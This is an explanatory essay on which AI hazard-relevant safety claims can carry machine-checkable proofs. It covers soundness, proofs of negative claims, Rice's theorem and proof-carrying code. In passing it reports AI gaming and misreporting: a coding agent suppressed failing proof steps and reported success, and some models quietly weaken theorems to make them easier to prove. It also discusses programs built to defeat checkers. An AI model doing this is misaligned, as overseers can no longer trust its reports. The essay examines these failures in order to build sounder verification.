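# Requiring AI systems to certify hazard-relevant claims: which safety claims can carry a checkable proof

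## What a checkable certificate is

A checkable certificate is data that comes with a claim and lets a reader confirm the claim without trusting whoever supplied it. Computer scientists have used such certificates for decades, mostly to catch wrong answers from software. They are now relevant to artificial intelligence because AI developers make claims about the dangers of their systems that outsiders have little means of confirming. A regulator who wants to require certificates has to know which of those claims could carry one, since some probably never will.

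A checkable certificate relies on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both larger than 1, whose product is 8,051. Finding them by trial takes a while, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication.

The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors of a 270-digit number from a well-known list of factoring challenges, and reports finding them on September 19 with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, says this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one graphics processor running for 30 years). An ordinary laptop can check the result by multiplying the two 135-digit factors, which takes far less than a second.

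Factoring takes a lot of work with the published methods, but no one has proved that it must. In November 2026, rumors spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had a fast method, but nobody had publicly confirmed one by November 25, according to The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026). Whether finding a solution is generally harder than checking one is still an open question, known as the P versus NP problem, although Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that AI systems have now proved an algebraic analogue of it. The certificate does not depend on any of this, because Weis's two numbers would still multiply to RSA-896 even if factoring became easy.

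### The vocabulary, from the same example

The *prover* is the party that produces the certificate, here Weis and Claude. Nobody has to trust the prover. The *certificate* is the pair of factors. This certificate is also a *witness*, a concrete example that proves something exists. Many other certificates are long chains of reasoning with no such example. The *checker* is the program that multiplies the pair and compares the result with RSA-896. The *specification* is the exact statement being checked: for the number N, there are whole numbers p and q, both greater than 1, with p × q = N.

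A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. Soundness is easy to get wrong. For example, the factors of RSA-896 end in 919 and 489, and the product of those endings ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. A reader can confirm this on paper, but a checker that compared only the last three digits would also accept 919 and 489 as factors of 3,391, which is prime. A checker that did the whole multiplication but did not require both numbers to exceed 1 would accept the pair 1 and N for any N.

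Some useful checkers are sound only up to a small, stated probability of error. In an interactive proof, the checker asks the prover random questions. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) defines soundness for such proofs to mean that a cheating prover has only a small probability of convincing the checker of a false statement. Tolerating that error saves resources. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) describes the goal as checking an answer with far fewer resources than solving the problem from scratch would take.

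*Completeness* means that an honest prover can get every true claim of the stated kind accepted. The multiplying checker is complete because every non-prime number has a suitable pair of factors. Completeness does not guarantee that anyone can find the pair. RSA-2048, a larger challenge number, also has factors, but the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed it as unfactored on December 1, 2026.

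Soundness matters much more for safety than completeness. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a set of checkers, written by AI agents, that are not designed to be complete. They may reject a correct certificate, which reduces coverage, so a rejection does not show whether the claim is true or false. A regulator should probably treat a rejected certificate the same way, as leaving the claim unsupported rather than as evidence that the system is dangerous.

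The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean what it seems to mean. For RSA-896, it includes the multiplication program, the computer, and the copy of the 270-digit number. Larger checks require trusting more. Philipp's checkers rely on a proof assistant, a program that tests mathematical proofs step by step against the rules of logic. Philipp lists the proof assistant's small core, called the *kernel*, as trusted, along with compilers, the code that reads input files, and the human review of the specifications. No human reviewed the proofs or the rest of the code.

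That human review is there because a specification can differ from what people had in mind. For example, the two factors of an RSA number that an AI model helped break do not show that RSA encryption no longer protects anything, because working systems use much larger numbers, but someone who hears the news may conclude that it does not. Showing that the factors are themselves prime also takes a separate certificate. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) makes the general point that a certificate shows that a formal condition holds, but not whether it was the right condition. The same problem arises in professional mathematics. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof of a result in fluid dynamics with the version in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and finds that the two do not correspond,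 so the check establishes the Lean statement but not the argument in the written paper.

### Certificates for negative claims

Factors show that something exists, whereas most safety claims are that something does not exist, such as an attack that gets through or an input that makes the program leak a password. When a solver (a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints) reports that it has found an attack, anyone can try the attack. Philipp points out that when it reports that none exists, there is nothing to inspect, and a wrong answer gives false assurance where assurance matters. Philipp found four solvers that wrongly reported that no solution existed, including z3, which the program verifier Verus relies on. Another solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one in its input.

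Negative claims can also carry certificates. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) give the simple example of checking whether two colors are enough to paint the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same color. A valid coloring proves that they are. If they are not, a program can prove it by returning a ring with an odd number of points, since the colors would have to alternate around the ring and cannot do so when the number is odd. In a warehouse with two storerooms, three chemicals that all react with one another form such a ring, which proves that the manager cannot store the stock safely.

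A network of 100 points has 2¹⁰⁰ possible colorings, but a reader can rule out all of them by checking the few lines in the odd ring. Whether a safety claim can carry a certificate depends largely on whether anyone knows of something similarly easy to check that would prove the claim. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 algorithms that certify their answers, and still described inventing a suitable certificate as an art.

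### Hazard-relevant claims, and why certificates appeal now

A *hazard-relevant claim* is a statement about an AI system that bears on whether the system could cause serious harm. One example is "The code around this agent never lets it write to files outside its own folder." Another is "This model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon," which is far harder to state precisely.

Developers make such claims in several kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's abilities, the developer's tests, and the risks the developer found. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous abilities call for which precautions. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some company policies and rules now call for one. The claims in these documents rest mostly on test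 results and the testers' judgment. Outsiders can rarely rerun the tests and have no way to repeat the judgment.

Experts are also struggling to judge AI output as fast as AI systems produce it. This is clearest in mathematics, where the output can be counted. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and came to 13 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days.

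In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, and that OpenAI has since retracted three of the others because of a sign error. Three retractions are too few to compare the two groups, but they show the kind of error that human readers have to catch when no machine has checked the argument.

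Certificates are attractive here because the checker can be much weaker than the prover. A schoolchild who could not factor a large number can still check a proposed factorization by multiplying. McConnell and colleagues noted in 2010 that users need not be able to understand a certifying program, as long as they can see why its certificate proves the answer. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) applies this to AI. It reports that a coding agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand, and it argues that users of such software need to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

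People still have to read the specification. The same essay warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Xena advises running some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and says that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody has yet done this systematically.

### Who certifies

The phrase "the AI system certifies" covers three arrangements, which differ in what the claim is about and in who answers for it.

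Sometimes the system proves something about its *output*. Claude's factors are one example. Another is proof-carrying code, an older technique in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys its host's safety rules. Gabbay would extend this technique to actions, so that an agent approving an invoice, for example, would first attach a proof that the approval satisfies an agreed policy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a related design by Amit and colleagues, the "self-proving model", in which a trained model has to convince a fixed checker of each answer it gives. The checker must be sound against every prover, but the model's success at convincing it is only an average over some range of questions. The user therefore gets a guarantee about each accepted answer but none about the model in general, which could factor a number and prove it while being dangerous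 in every other respect.

A proof about the system itself, such as "This model will never give out such-and-such instructions," would have to cover everything the model might do, including on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers have built certificates for some narrower facts. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions proofs of learning, which certify that a developer trained a model on certain data with certain settings, and proofs of inference, which certify that a given model produces a given output on a given input. Both could help an inspector who needs to know which model is running. Neither shows whether the model is harmless, and a proof of inference is valid even if the output is false.

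Finally, the *developer* may supply the proof. The developer has the model, the training records and the surrounding software, so it can make claims about the whole system, including safeguards the model cannot access. Its engineers may well have an AI system write the proof. A legal requirement to supply the proof will usually have to apply to the developer, whoever writes it, because a regulator can fine a company but not a model.

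### Why the prover's identity drops out

In early September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and wrote that it divides RSA-260, another of the challenge numbers. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* described his method as a mystery. Lu had mentioned only "good old paper and pencil" and seemed not to have used AI. *Is RSA broken?* now attributes the result to AI-assisted software running on graphics processors. Anyone can check that the number divides RSA-260 by doing the division, without knowing how Lu found it.

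A sound checker rejects false claims from every prover, so it doesn't matter whether a certificate came from an honest engineer or from an AI system trying to deceive its overseers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which applies interactive proofs to AI safety, uses a strong form of soundness that holds even against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power, while the honest prover needs only a moderate amount.

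In some systems, however, called *arguments*, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. The compact cryptographic proofs that Gabbay has in mind are arguments. Their soundness depends on what the prover can compute, though still not on who the prover is, and AI has made what provers can compute harder to predict. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI at Anthropic, for certain lattice problems that standards bodies had expected to stay hard. The attack needs a quantum computer and is impractical for now, but a certificate scheme that relied on those problems would still have lost some of its security.

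Unlike a checkable certificate, a digital signature shows that whoever sent a message held a particular key. A person can sign the wrong factors, and the signature will still be valid. Gabbay proposes trusting an action for the evidence it carries instead of for its origin. In everyday language, "certificate" can also mean a signed statement. The certificate that an inspection body issues to a factory is a signed opinion, and the one that a website presents to a browser is a signed statement about a key. An attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement about which program it ran, is also a signature. It identifies the program but doesn't show whether the program is any good.

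A model's own assurance is even weaker. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that could not complete a proof, used an assumption to suppress the failing steps, and reported success. Philipp does not count evidence an agent produces about its own work, and requires a separate agent to rerun every check from a clean start.

An audit opinion deserves more weight than that, and it can cover matters that no one knows how to specify formally, such as whether staff take a company's safety policy seriously. But it depends on the auditor's competence, independence and access, and its readers cannot repeat the work. Outsiders also cannot repeat the check if a developer announces that a checker accepted its safety proof but withholds the proof, so they have only the developer's word. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing for Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has checked,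 but concedes that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. Where publishing the proof would expose trade secrets, a zero-knowledge proof would at least let outsiders check the claim without seeing the private data behind it.

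## Sorting safety claims by whether a proof is possible

A certificate can only help with a claim that has a proof, and many safety claims are not yet in a form that could have one. Three questions sort most of them:

1. Is everything the claim mentions a defined mathematical object?
2. Is the range it covers (such as "for every input") defined?
3. Is there a proof that someone can find and check at acceptable cost?

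The claim "This agent never sends a harmful email" is not precise enough to prove, because harm is not a mathematical object. The agent's code is a mathematical object, since the rules of the programming language fix what each instruction does. So are the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a list of email addresses. The developer could instead claim that the agent never emails anyone outside a certain list, which is precise enough to prove but would still allow a threatening email to someone on the list.

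The claim must also specify what "never" covers. It could be one conversation, or every conversation of any length, including those in which a website tries to mislead the agent. How hard the proof is depends on what the developer tries to prove. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will never choose a forbidden address. But the developer could route all email through a few lines of ordinary code that check the address, and prove that this code always refuses forbidden ones.

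People must define a claim's terms and the range it covers before even a stronger AI prover can prove it. If a claim is well defined but proving it would take a lot of work, better AI may help, since AI has already cut the time for some proofs about software from months to days.

### Eight claims

| Claim | Terms defined? | Range defined? | Proof at acceptable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parser (a program that reads files) never writes outside its memory | Yes: the code and the rules of its language | Yes: every possible file | Often |
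| An agent's payment stays within its limit | Yes: two amounts in one currency | Yes: one payment, or all payments through one gateway | Yes: compare two numbers |
| A reported test score came from this model and this test | Yes: the weights, the test file and the scoring program | Yes: one run | Possible, but expensive for large models |
| The training data held none of the listed documents | Yes for exact copies, no for paraphrases | Yes, if the developer has committed to one dataset | Yes for that dataset; harder to prove that training used it |
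| A classifier's answer is stable under small input changes | Yes: the weights and a measure of distance | Yes around a given input; no for "all realistic images" | For small networks; harder as they grow |
| The rate of harmful answers on a stated prompt distribution is under 0.1% | Only if a fixed program grades the answers | Yes, if a program generates the prompts | Rarely; sampling gives statistical evidence |
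| A model can break a given program | Yes, if "break" means something like "crash" | Yes: one example is enough | Yes, once someone has the example |
| A model cannot give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon | No | No | No: there is no exact statement to prove |

Some of these claims can be proved only in a narrow form. A developer can prove that no file in a dataset exactly matches a listed document, but the proof would not rule out a translation of that document. Proving the claim about harmful answers requires a program to grade the answers, so the proof covers only the program's grades, which may differ from a person's.

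An exact proof of the 0.1% rate would have to follow the model's calculations across the whole prompt distribution, so testers sample instead. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to 3,000 independent random prompts would be less than 5%. Seeing none is therefore useful evidence, and probably enough for many purposes, but readers still have to trust that the testers drew the prompts at random and reported every answer.

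The weapons claim is not yet precise enough for anyone to attempt a proof. Nobody has defined what counts as a novice or as meaningful help, or which people and conversations the claim covers.

### A proof that no solution exists

It is tempting to blame the word "cannot" for this, but the ring of three chemicals also proved that something cannot be done. The small logic formula that Philipp uses as an example shows such a proof step by step. Each of x and y is either true or false, and all four lines must hold:

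1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

In a security analysis, lines like these would describe what an attack needs in order to succeed. A proof that they have no solution would then rule out every attack that they describe. A reader could simply try all four combinations of true and false here, but not with a hundred variables. The proof takes two steps, which add two lines:

5. x (from lines 1 and 2). Suppose x is false. Line 1 then forces y to be true, which makes line 2 false. So x must be true.
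6. Contradiction (from lines 5, 3 and 4). Since x is true, line 3 forces y to be true, which makes line 4 false.

Each step lists the earlier lines it needs, in the order it uses them, so the checker never has to search. Philipp's checkers read a format called LRAT that works this way. An older format, DRAT, leaves out these hints, so its checkers have to search for the right lines. Without line 4, the formula has a solution, with x and y both true, so step 6 no longer reaches a contradiction and the check fails, as it should.

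The SAT Competition, a contest for programs that solve such formulas, already requires certificates for negative answers. Its *Output Format* requires a solver in the main track to write a proof to a file whenever it reports that a formula has no solution. The solver may instead answer "unknown". Under the contest's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a wrong answer or a wrong certificate disqualifies the solver. A regulator could reasonably copy these rules, particularly the one that allows "unknown" as an answer.

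Such certificates can be very large. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest ones at recent competitions are approaching a terabyte. No known format keeps them short for every formula without a solution. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) notes that such a format exists only if recognizing these formulas is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers all have short, quickly checkable certificates. It is not known whether this is the case. Interactive proofs might avoid the size problem because the checker doesn't have to read the whole certificate.

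A recent breakthrough has not much changed the amount of computation required. In October 2026 two papers refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard version of this logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time. But *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this kind give no gain on general 3-SAT until a formula has about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is too large for any computer to store.

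### Capability claims need only a witness

A tester who wants to prove that a model can break a given program can publish an input that makes the program crash, which anyone with a copy of the program can try. The crash shows only that the program has a flaw, since a person might have found the input without the model. The tester can also publish the prompt, the model version and the random settings, so that others with access to the model can repeat the run.

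Failed attempts prove much less, because even if a hundred testers cannot get a model to break the program, the next one may succeed with a better prompt. It is sometimes still possible to prove that the model cannot break the program, by proving that the program itself has no flaw of the relevant kind. No model, including those that do not exist yet, could then break it in that way. Biologists have no comparable way to prove that a human body has no weakness.

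The easiest capability claims to certify are claims that a model is dangerous in some specific way. Developers have little reason to volunteer these, so regulators may have to rely on outside testers for the witnesses that prove them.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Several writers argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety, and most of them rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

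In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI with a short argument. Suppose a verifier could correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, acts unsafely if the verdict is "safe", and acts safely if the verdict is "unsafe". The verdict is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

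Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what this means for certificates. Suppose the rule is that a program must never erase the disk. Every violation has a certificate, namely the number of steps after which the program erases the disk, and a checker can confirm it by running the program for that many steps. But no sound checker has a certificate for every program that obeys the rule. Pérez-Acle's example, adapted to the disk, is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and erases the disk if one is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Pérez-Acle tested every even number up to 2,000,004 and found no violation, but this does not rule out one at a larger number.

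For other rules, neither obedience nor violation has a certificate in general. Examples are rules that a program must never let its published output depend on a secret, or must eventually answer every request. An observer cannot distinguish a program that will never answer from one that is slow. Replacing "eventually" with "within ten seconds" removes that difficulty, so it helps to include a deadline in a claim where possible.

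Any sound checker also misses a safe program of about its own size. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and erases the disk if it finds one. A sound checker can never accept such a certificate, so the program searches forever and does no harm. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers, and each consisted of the checker plus fewer than 1,000 characters of extra code. This argument proves that the program is safe if the checker is sound. A second checker that assumes the first is sound could therefore certify the program, though it would miss another safe program.

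It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. A program that contains no instruction for erasing the disk, and has no way to acquire one, will not erase it. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a toy language, and sound methods certified 98.2 percent of them as safe. Results for such tiny programs are weak evidence about real software, and weaker still about code from an AI system trying to get past the checker. But they support Pérez-Acle's view that the obstacle comes from programs designed to defeat the checker, and seldom from ordinary ones.

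Designers can also choose programs that are easy to prove safe. The eBPF verifier, which protects the core of the Linux operating system, admits only extension programs that it can prove safe. It rejects some harmless programs, which their developers then have to rewrite. Pérez-Acle shows that this kind of screening can work well if a verifier isn't required to admit every safe program. The verifier needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must reject.

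### Finite systems and changing systems

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and time, which real computers lack. With a limit on running time, a checker can decide whether a claim about a program's behavior is true by running the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend about the whole time limit on some programs, so a faster one must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

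Neural networks have the same problem. Melo and colleagues point out that a network of fixed size always finishes running, so a verifier could in principle test every input. But an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, which is about 10³⁰ for a black-and-white image of only 100 pixels. Proofs for networks therefore have to cover many inputs at once.

No algorithm can decide whether every agent that writes and runs programs is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. Limiting the agent's memory and running time makes the problem solvable, but it is still PSPACE-complete, meaning that no known method handles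 every case in reasonable time. The paper's title overstates this result, since a developer who lets an agent call only ten fixed functions has a much smaller problem than one who gives it a general-purpose computer.

Franco and Gershenson also warn that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. They cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which combinations of language models produced vulnerable code in 43 percent of trials, compared with 3 percent for single models. A claim about an agent should therefore state which other systems its range includes. The experiment is consistent with the advice of Melo and colleagues, who want developers to build AI systems from parts with proofs of safety, because they also require a proof that each way of joining the parts preserves the proven property. The combinations in the experiment had no such proof.

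Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can tell, for every system that modifies itself, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behavior can have a lasting certificate, but it concedes that someone can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. This is most of what a regulator needs, since a rule could require a new certificate for each new version. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as giving up some generality, and a system under such a rule could indeed not adopt every improvement it found. That limit seems reasonable for a system that could cause serious harm.

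### The argument from complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that safety verification has a different kind of limit. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, but the results of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the results themselves. In Hasan's argument, x is the record of a single interaction: an input, the system's output, and the policy the output should obey.

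Hasan proves that, for any sound formal theory, there is a threshold above which the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x obeys the policy, and K(x) > n". Suppose it could do so for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then search through the theory's proofs, stop at the first one of this form, and print its x. The program would need c bits of fixed code plus about log n bits to store n, so K(x) would be at most c + O(log n). For large n this is less than n, which contradicts the proved statement that K(x) > n. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant behavior above any given level of complexity.

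This conclusion does not follow. The proof shows only that the combined statement cannot be proved, and the part about complexity is the reason. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory cannot prove that any particular piece of data has complexity above a certain threshold. Proving that x obeys the policy is a separate task and can be easy. Suppose an agent pays $40 under a $50 limit, and the invoice comes with a million random digits. The record is highly complex, but a checker only needs to compare 40 with 50.

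Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, give an even simpler counterexample to this kind of inference. Ordinary arithmetic proves every statement of the form n + 1 = 1 + n, although these statements grow in complexity without limit as n grows. More generally, if a program can always check whether an output obeys the policy, a record of its run is a proof, however complex the input was.

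Calude and Jürgensen show that a version of Chaitin's idea does hold if a statement's length is subtracted from its complexity. They also prove that the chance that a true statement of length n is provable falls to zero as n grows. That result concerns all true statements of a given length, but developers can choose to make statements that have proofs. Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998) shows that the threshold depends on an arbitrary numbering of the possible programs, and that a suitable numbering makes it zero for any given theory, so the threshold doesn't measure how capable a verifier is.

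Hasan's remedy is to attach a separate proof to each instance. If the limit were real, this would not avoid it, because the verifier in Hasan's definition already receives a proof for each instance. The better argument for separate proofs is that they take less work. Showing that one payment does not exceed its cap takes a single comparison, while showing that a model will always choose a permitted payment may be more than anyone can do.

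Checking each action separately can also give a general guarantee, if no action can happen unchecked. Melo and colleagues describe a filter in which a judging program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system always satisfies the judge, whatever the model does. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. This is easy for a spending limit, and the developer then has to prove that no payment can bypass the code that enforces the limit.

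## Proving that code is safe

A proof that no payment can bypass a spending limit is a proof about ordinary code. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed proof-carrying code, a method for attaching such proofs to programs.

The method helps anyone who has to run a stranger's program. The owner of the computer, or *host*, could check every memory access while the program runs, but this slows the program down. Necula and Lee had the supplier do the hard work in advance:

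1. The host publishes a safety policy, such as a list of memory addresses that programs may read.
2. A tool called a verification-condition generator goes through the program and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The host runs the generator on the program it has received, and checks that the attached proof really proves the resulting formula.
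5. If the check succeeds, the host runs the program at full speed.

Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, points out that the supplier and the host each run the generator themselves. The supplier therefore can't substitute an easier formula. If someone alters the program in transit, the host's generator produces the formula for the altered program, and the old proof passes only if that program is safe too.

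### One memory access, step by step

Appel uses a simple policy in which programs may read only addresses 0 to 999. The short program below must obey it. In the program, r1, r2 and r3 are registers, which are small storage slots in the processor. Register r1 starts with a whole number that a stranger may have chosen.

1. If r1 is 250 or more, go to line 4.
2. Set r2 to 4 × r1.
3. Load the contents of address r2 + 3 into r3.
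4. Return to the host.

Only line 3 reads memory, so the generator starts there and works backward. The policy requires 0 ≤ r2 + 3 < 1000. Line 2 has just set r2 to 4 × r1, so this becomes 0 ≤ 4 × r1 + 3 < 1000. The program gets past line 1 only if r1 is less than 250. The formula is therefore:

For every whole number r1 ≥ 0, if r1 < 250, then 0 ≤ 4 × r1 + 3 < 1000.

The proof is that if r1 is less than 250, it is at most 249, so 4 × r1 + 3 is at most 999. A full proof would use the processor's arithmetic, in which numbers that grow too large wrap around to zero, but no number here is large enough to do so.

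Suppose the programmer had typed 251 in line 1 by mistake. With r1 = 250 the program would read address 1003, so the formula would be false and have no proof. A tester who picked values at random from the roughly four billion that fit in a 32-bit register would almost certainly miss 250.

Most real programs also contain loops, which take more work. The supplier has to find an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, such as "the reading position is never past the end of the file." A checker can confirm an invariant fairly easily, but finding the right one may take a person days.

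### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on each piece of incoming network data to decide which application should receive it. They wrote four filters in assembly language, none longer than a few dozen instructions, and generated the proofs automatically. Each filter with its proof took up between a few hundred bytes and about a kilobyte. The host needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to check each proof and had to check it only once.

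The filters then ran without added safety checks. They were roughly ten times as fast as filters for the Berkeley Packet Filter, the standard system at the time, which interpreted each instruction as it ran. They were also faster, by smaller margins, than filters with extra instructions inserted to check memory accesses, and than filters written in Modula-3, a language with built-in safety checks. The few milliseconds spent checking the proof beforehand hardly matter for a filter that handles millions of packets.

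The Linux verifier for eBPF, which grew out of the Berkeley Packet Filter, does a similar job today. It analyzes the program directly instead of checking a proof from the supplier. Suppliers don't have to produce a proof, but users have to trust the whole analysis.

### Removing the generator from the trusted base

Proof-carrying code, as Necula and Lee designed it, relies on a large trusted component, the generator. Appel reports that the generator in one commercial version is 23,000 lines of C. A bug in it could produce the wrong formula, and a flawless proof of that formula would not show that the program is safe.

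Appel's alternative, *foundational* proof-carrying code, has no generator. It starts from a mathematical description of the processor. A state of the machine consists of the register contents r and the memory contents m, and each instruction is a rule that relates one state to the next. For an instruction that loads the contents of address r(j) + c into register i, the rule allows a step from (r, m) to (r′, m′) if:

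- r′(i) = m(r(j) + c), so register i receives the right value
- every other register, and all of memory, stays the same
- r(j) + c is an address that the policy allows programs to read.

The last condition builds the safety policy into the machine. A real processor would carry out a forbidden load, but the mathematical one has no next state and gets stuck. The definition of safety then takes one line. Writing s → s′ for a single step and s →* s′ for any number of steps:

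A state s is safe if, for every s′ with s →* s′, there is some s″ with s′ → s″.

A program is safe if it never gets stuck, whatever was in the registers and memory when it started. The faulty version of the example gets stuck at line 3 when r1 is 250. The supplier has to prove from these definitions and the ordinary rules of logic that its program never gets stuck. All the reasoning that used to be inside the generator is now in the proof, where the host can check it.

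An incomplete description of the processor doesn't compromise safety, because Appel treats any instruction without a rule as illegal, and a program that uses one gets no certificate. A wrong rule would be much worse, because the supplier could then prove something false about the real processor.

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built such a system for the Sparc processor and counted what a user has to trust. It came to less than 2,700 lines. The specification accounted for 1,865 of them:

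| Part of the specification | Lines |
|---|---|
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| How to decode instructions from numbers | 460 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| Logic | 135 |
| The safety rule itself | 105 |

The program that checks proofs and loads the code made up the rest, roughly 800 lines. SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying system for Java programs, had a trusted base of 36,000 lines, and ordinary Java systems had between 50,000 and 200,000. Appel and colleagues cite a finding that early web browsers with Java averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a 200,000-line system would have about 67 such bugs and the 2,700-line foundational checker about one. This is only a rough guide, since a line of logic is harder to get right than a line of browser code, but the checker is short enough for one person to read carefully.

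### Why the method stayed rare

Small checkers existed by 2003, but hardly anyone outside research used them for general software because the proofs took too much work to produce. Appel explains that a compiler can generate a memory-safety proof automatically if the programming language keeps track of what kind of data each location holds. C doesn't do this reliably, so people had to write the proofs for the great deal of critical software written in C.

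The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. According to the project's own retrospective, cited in Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the kernel.

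Langley writes that a person can work on a proof for hours before realizing that the statement is false. Automatic solvers help with simple cases, but a small change can leave one running for hours with no sign of whether it will finish. When the code changes, someone also has to repair the proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that older languages such as COBOL may lack the precise definitions that a proof needs, and that users may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

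Language models can take over this work, since a sound checker catches their mistakes. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) forecast that they would change the economics of verification, and they did so within a year.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic published the largest example so far in October 2026. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a company that specializes in proofs about software. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

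Writing 123 specifications of what to prove about the libraries would have been slow, so the researchers reused existing tests. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watching for failures. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library.

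Consider a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data. Its fuzz test might pass the bytes to the JSON reader, release the memory afterward and exit. A fuzzer shows that this works for the inputs it has tried. The researchers turned the same few lines into a claim about every input:

The compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

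There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. A fuzzer that tried a million inputs per second for a century would test about 2⁵¹ of them. A proof covers them all by reasoning about groups of inputs at once, as the four-line example did for every r1 below 250.

An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects to hold at a given point in the program. Fuzz tests can include assertions about results. For example, a test for a compression library might assert that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original. A proof based on that test would establish much more than the absence of crashes.

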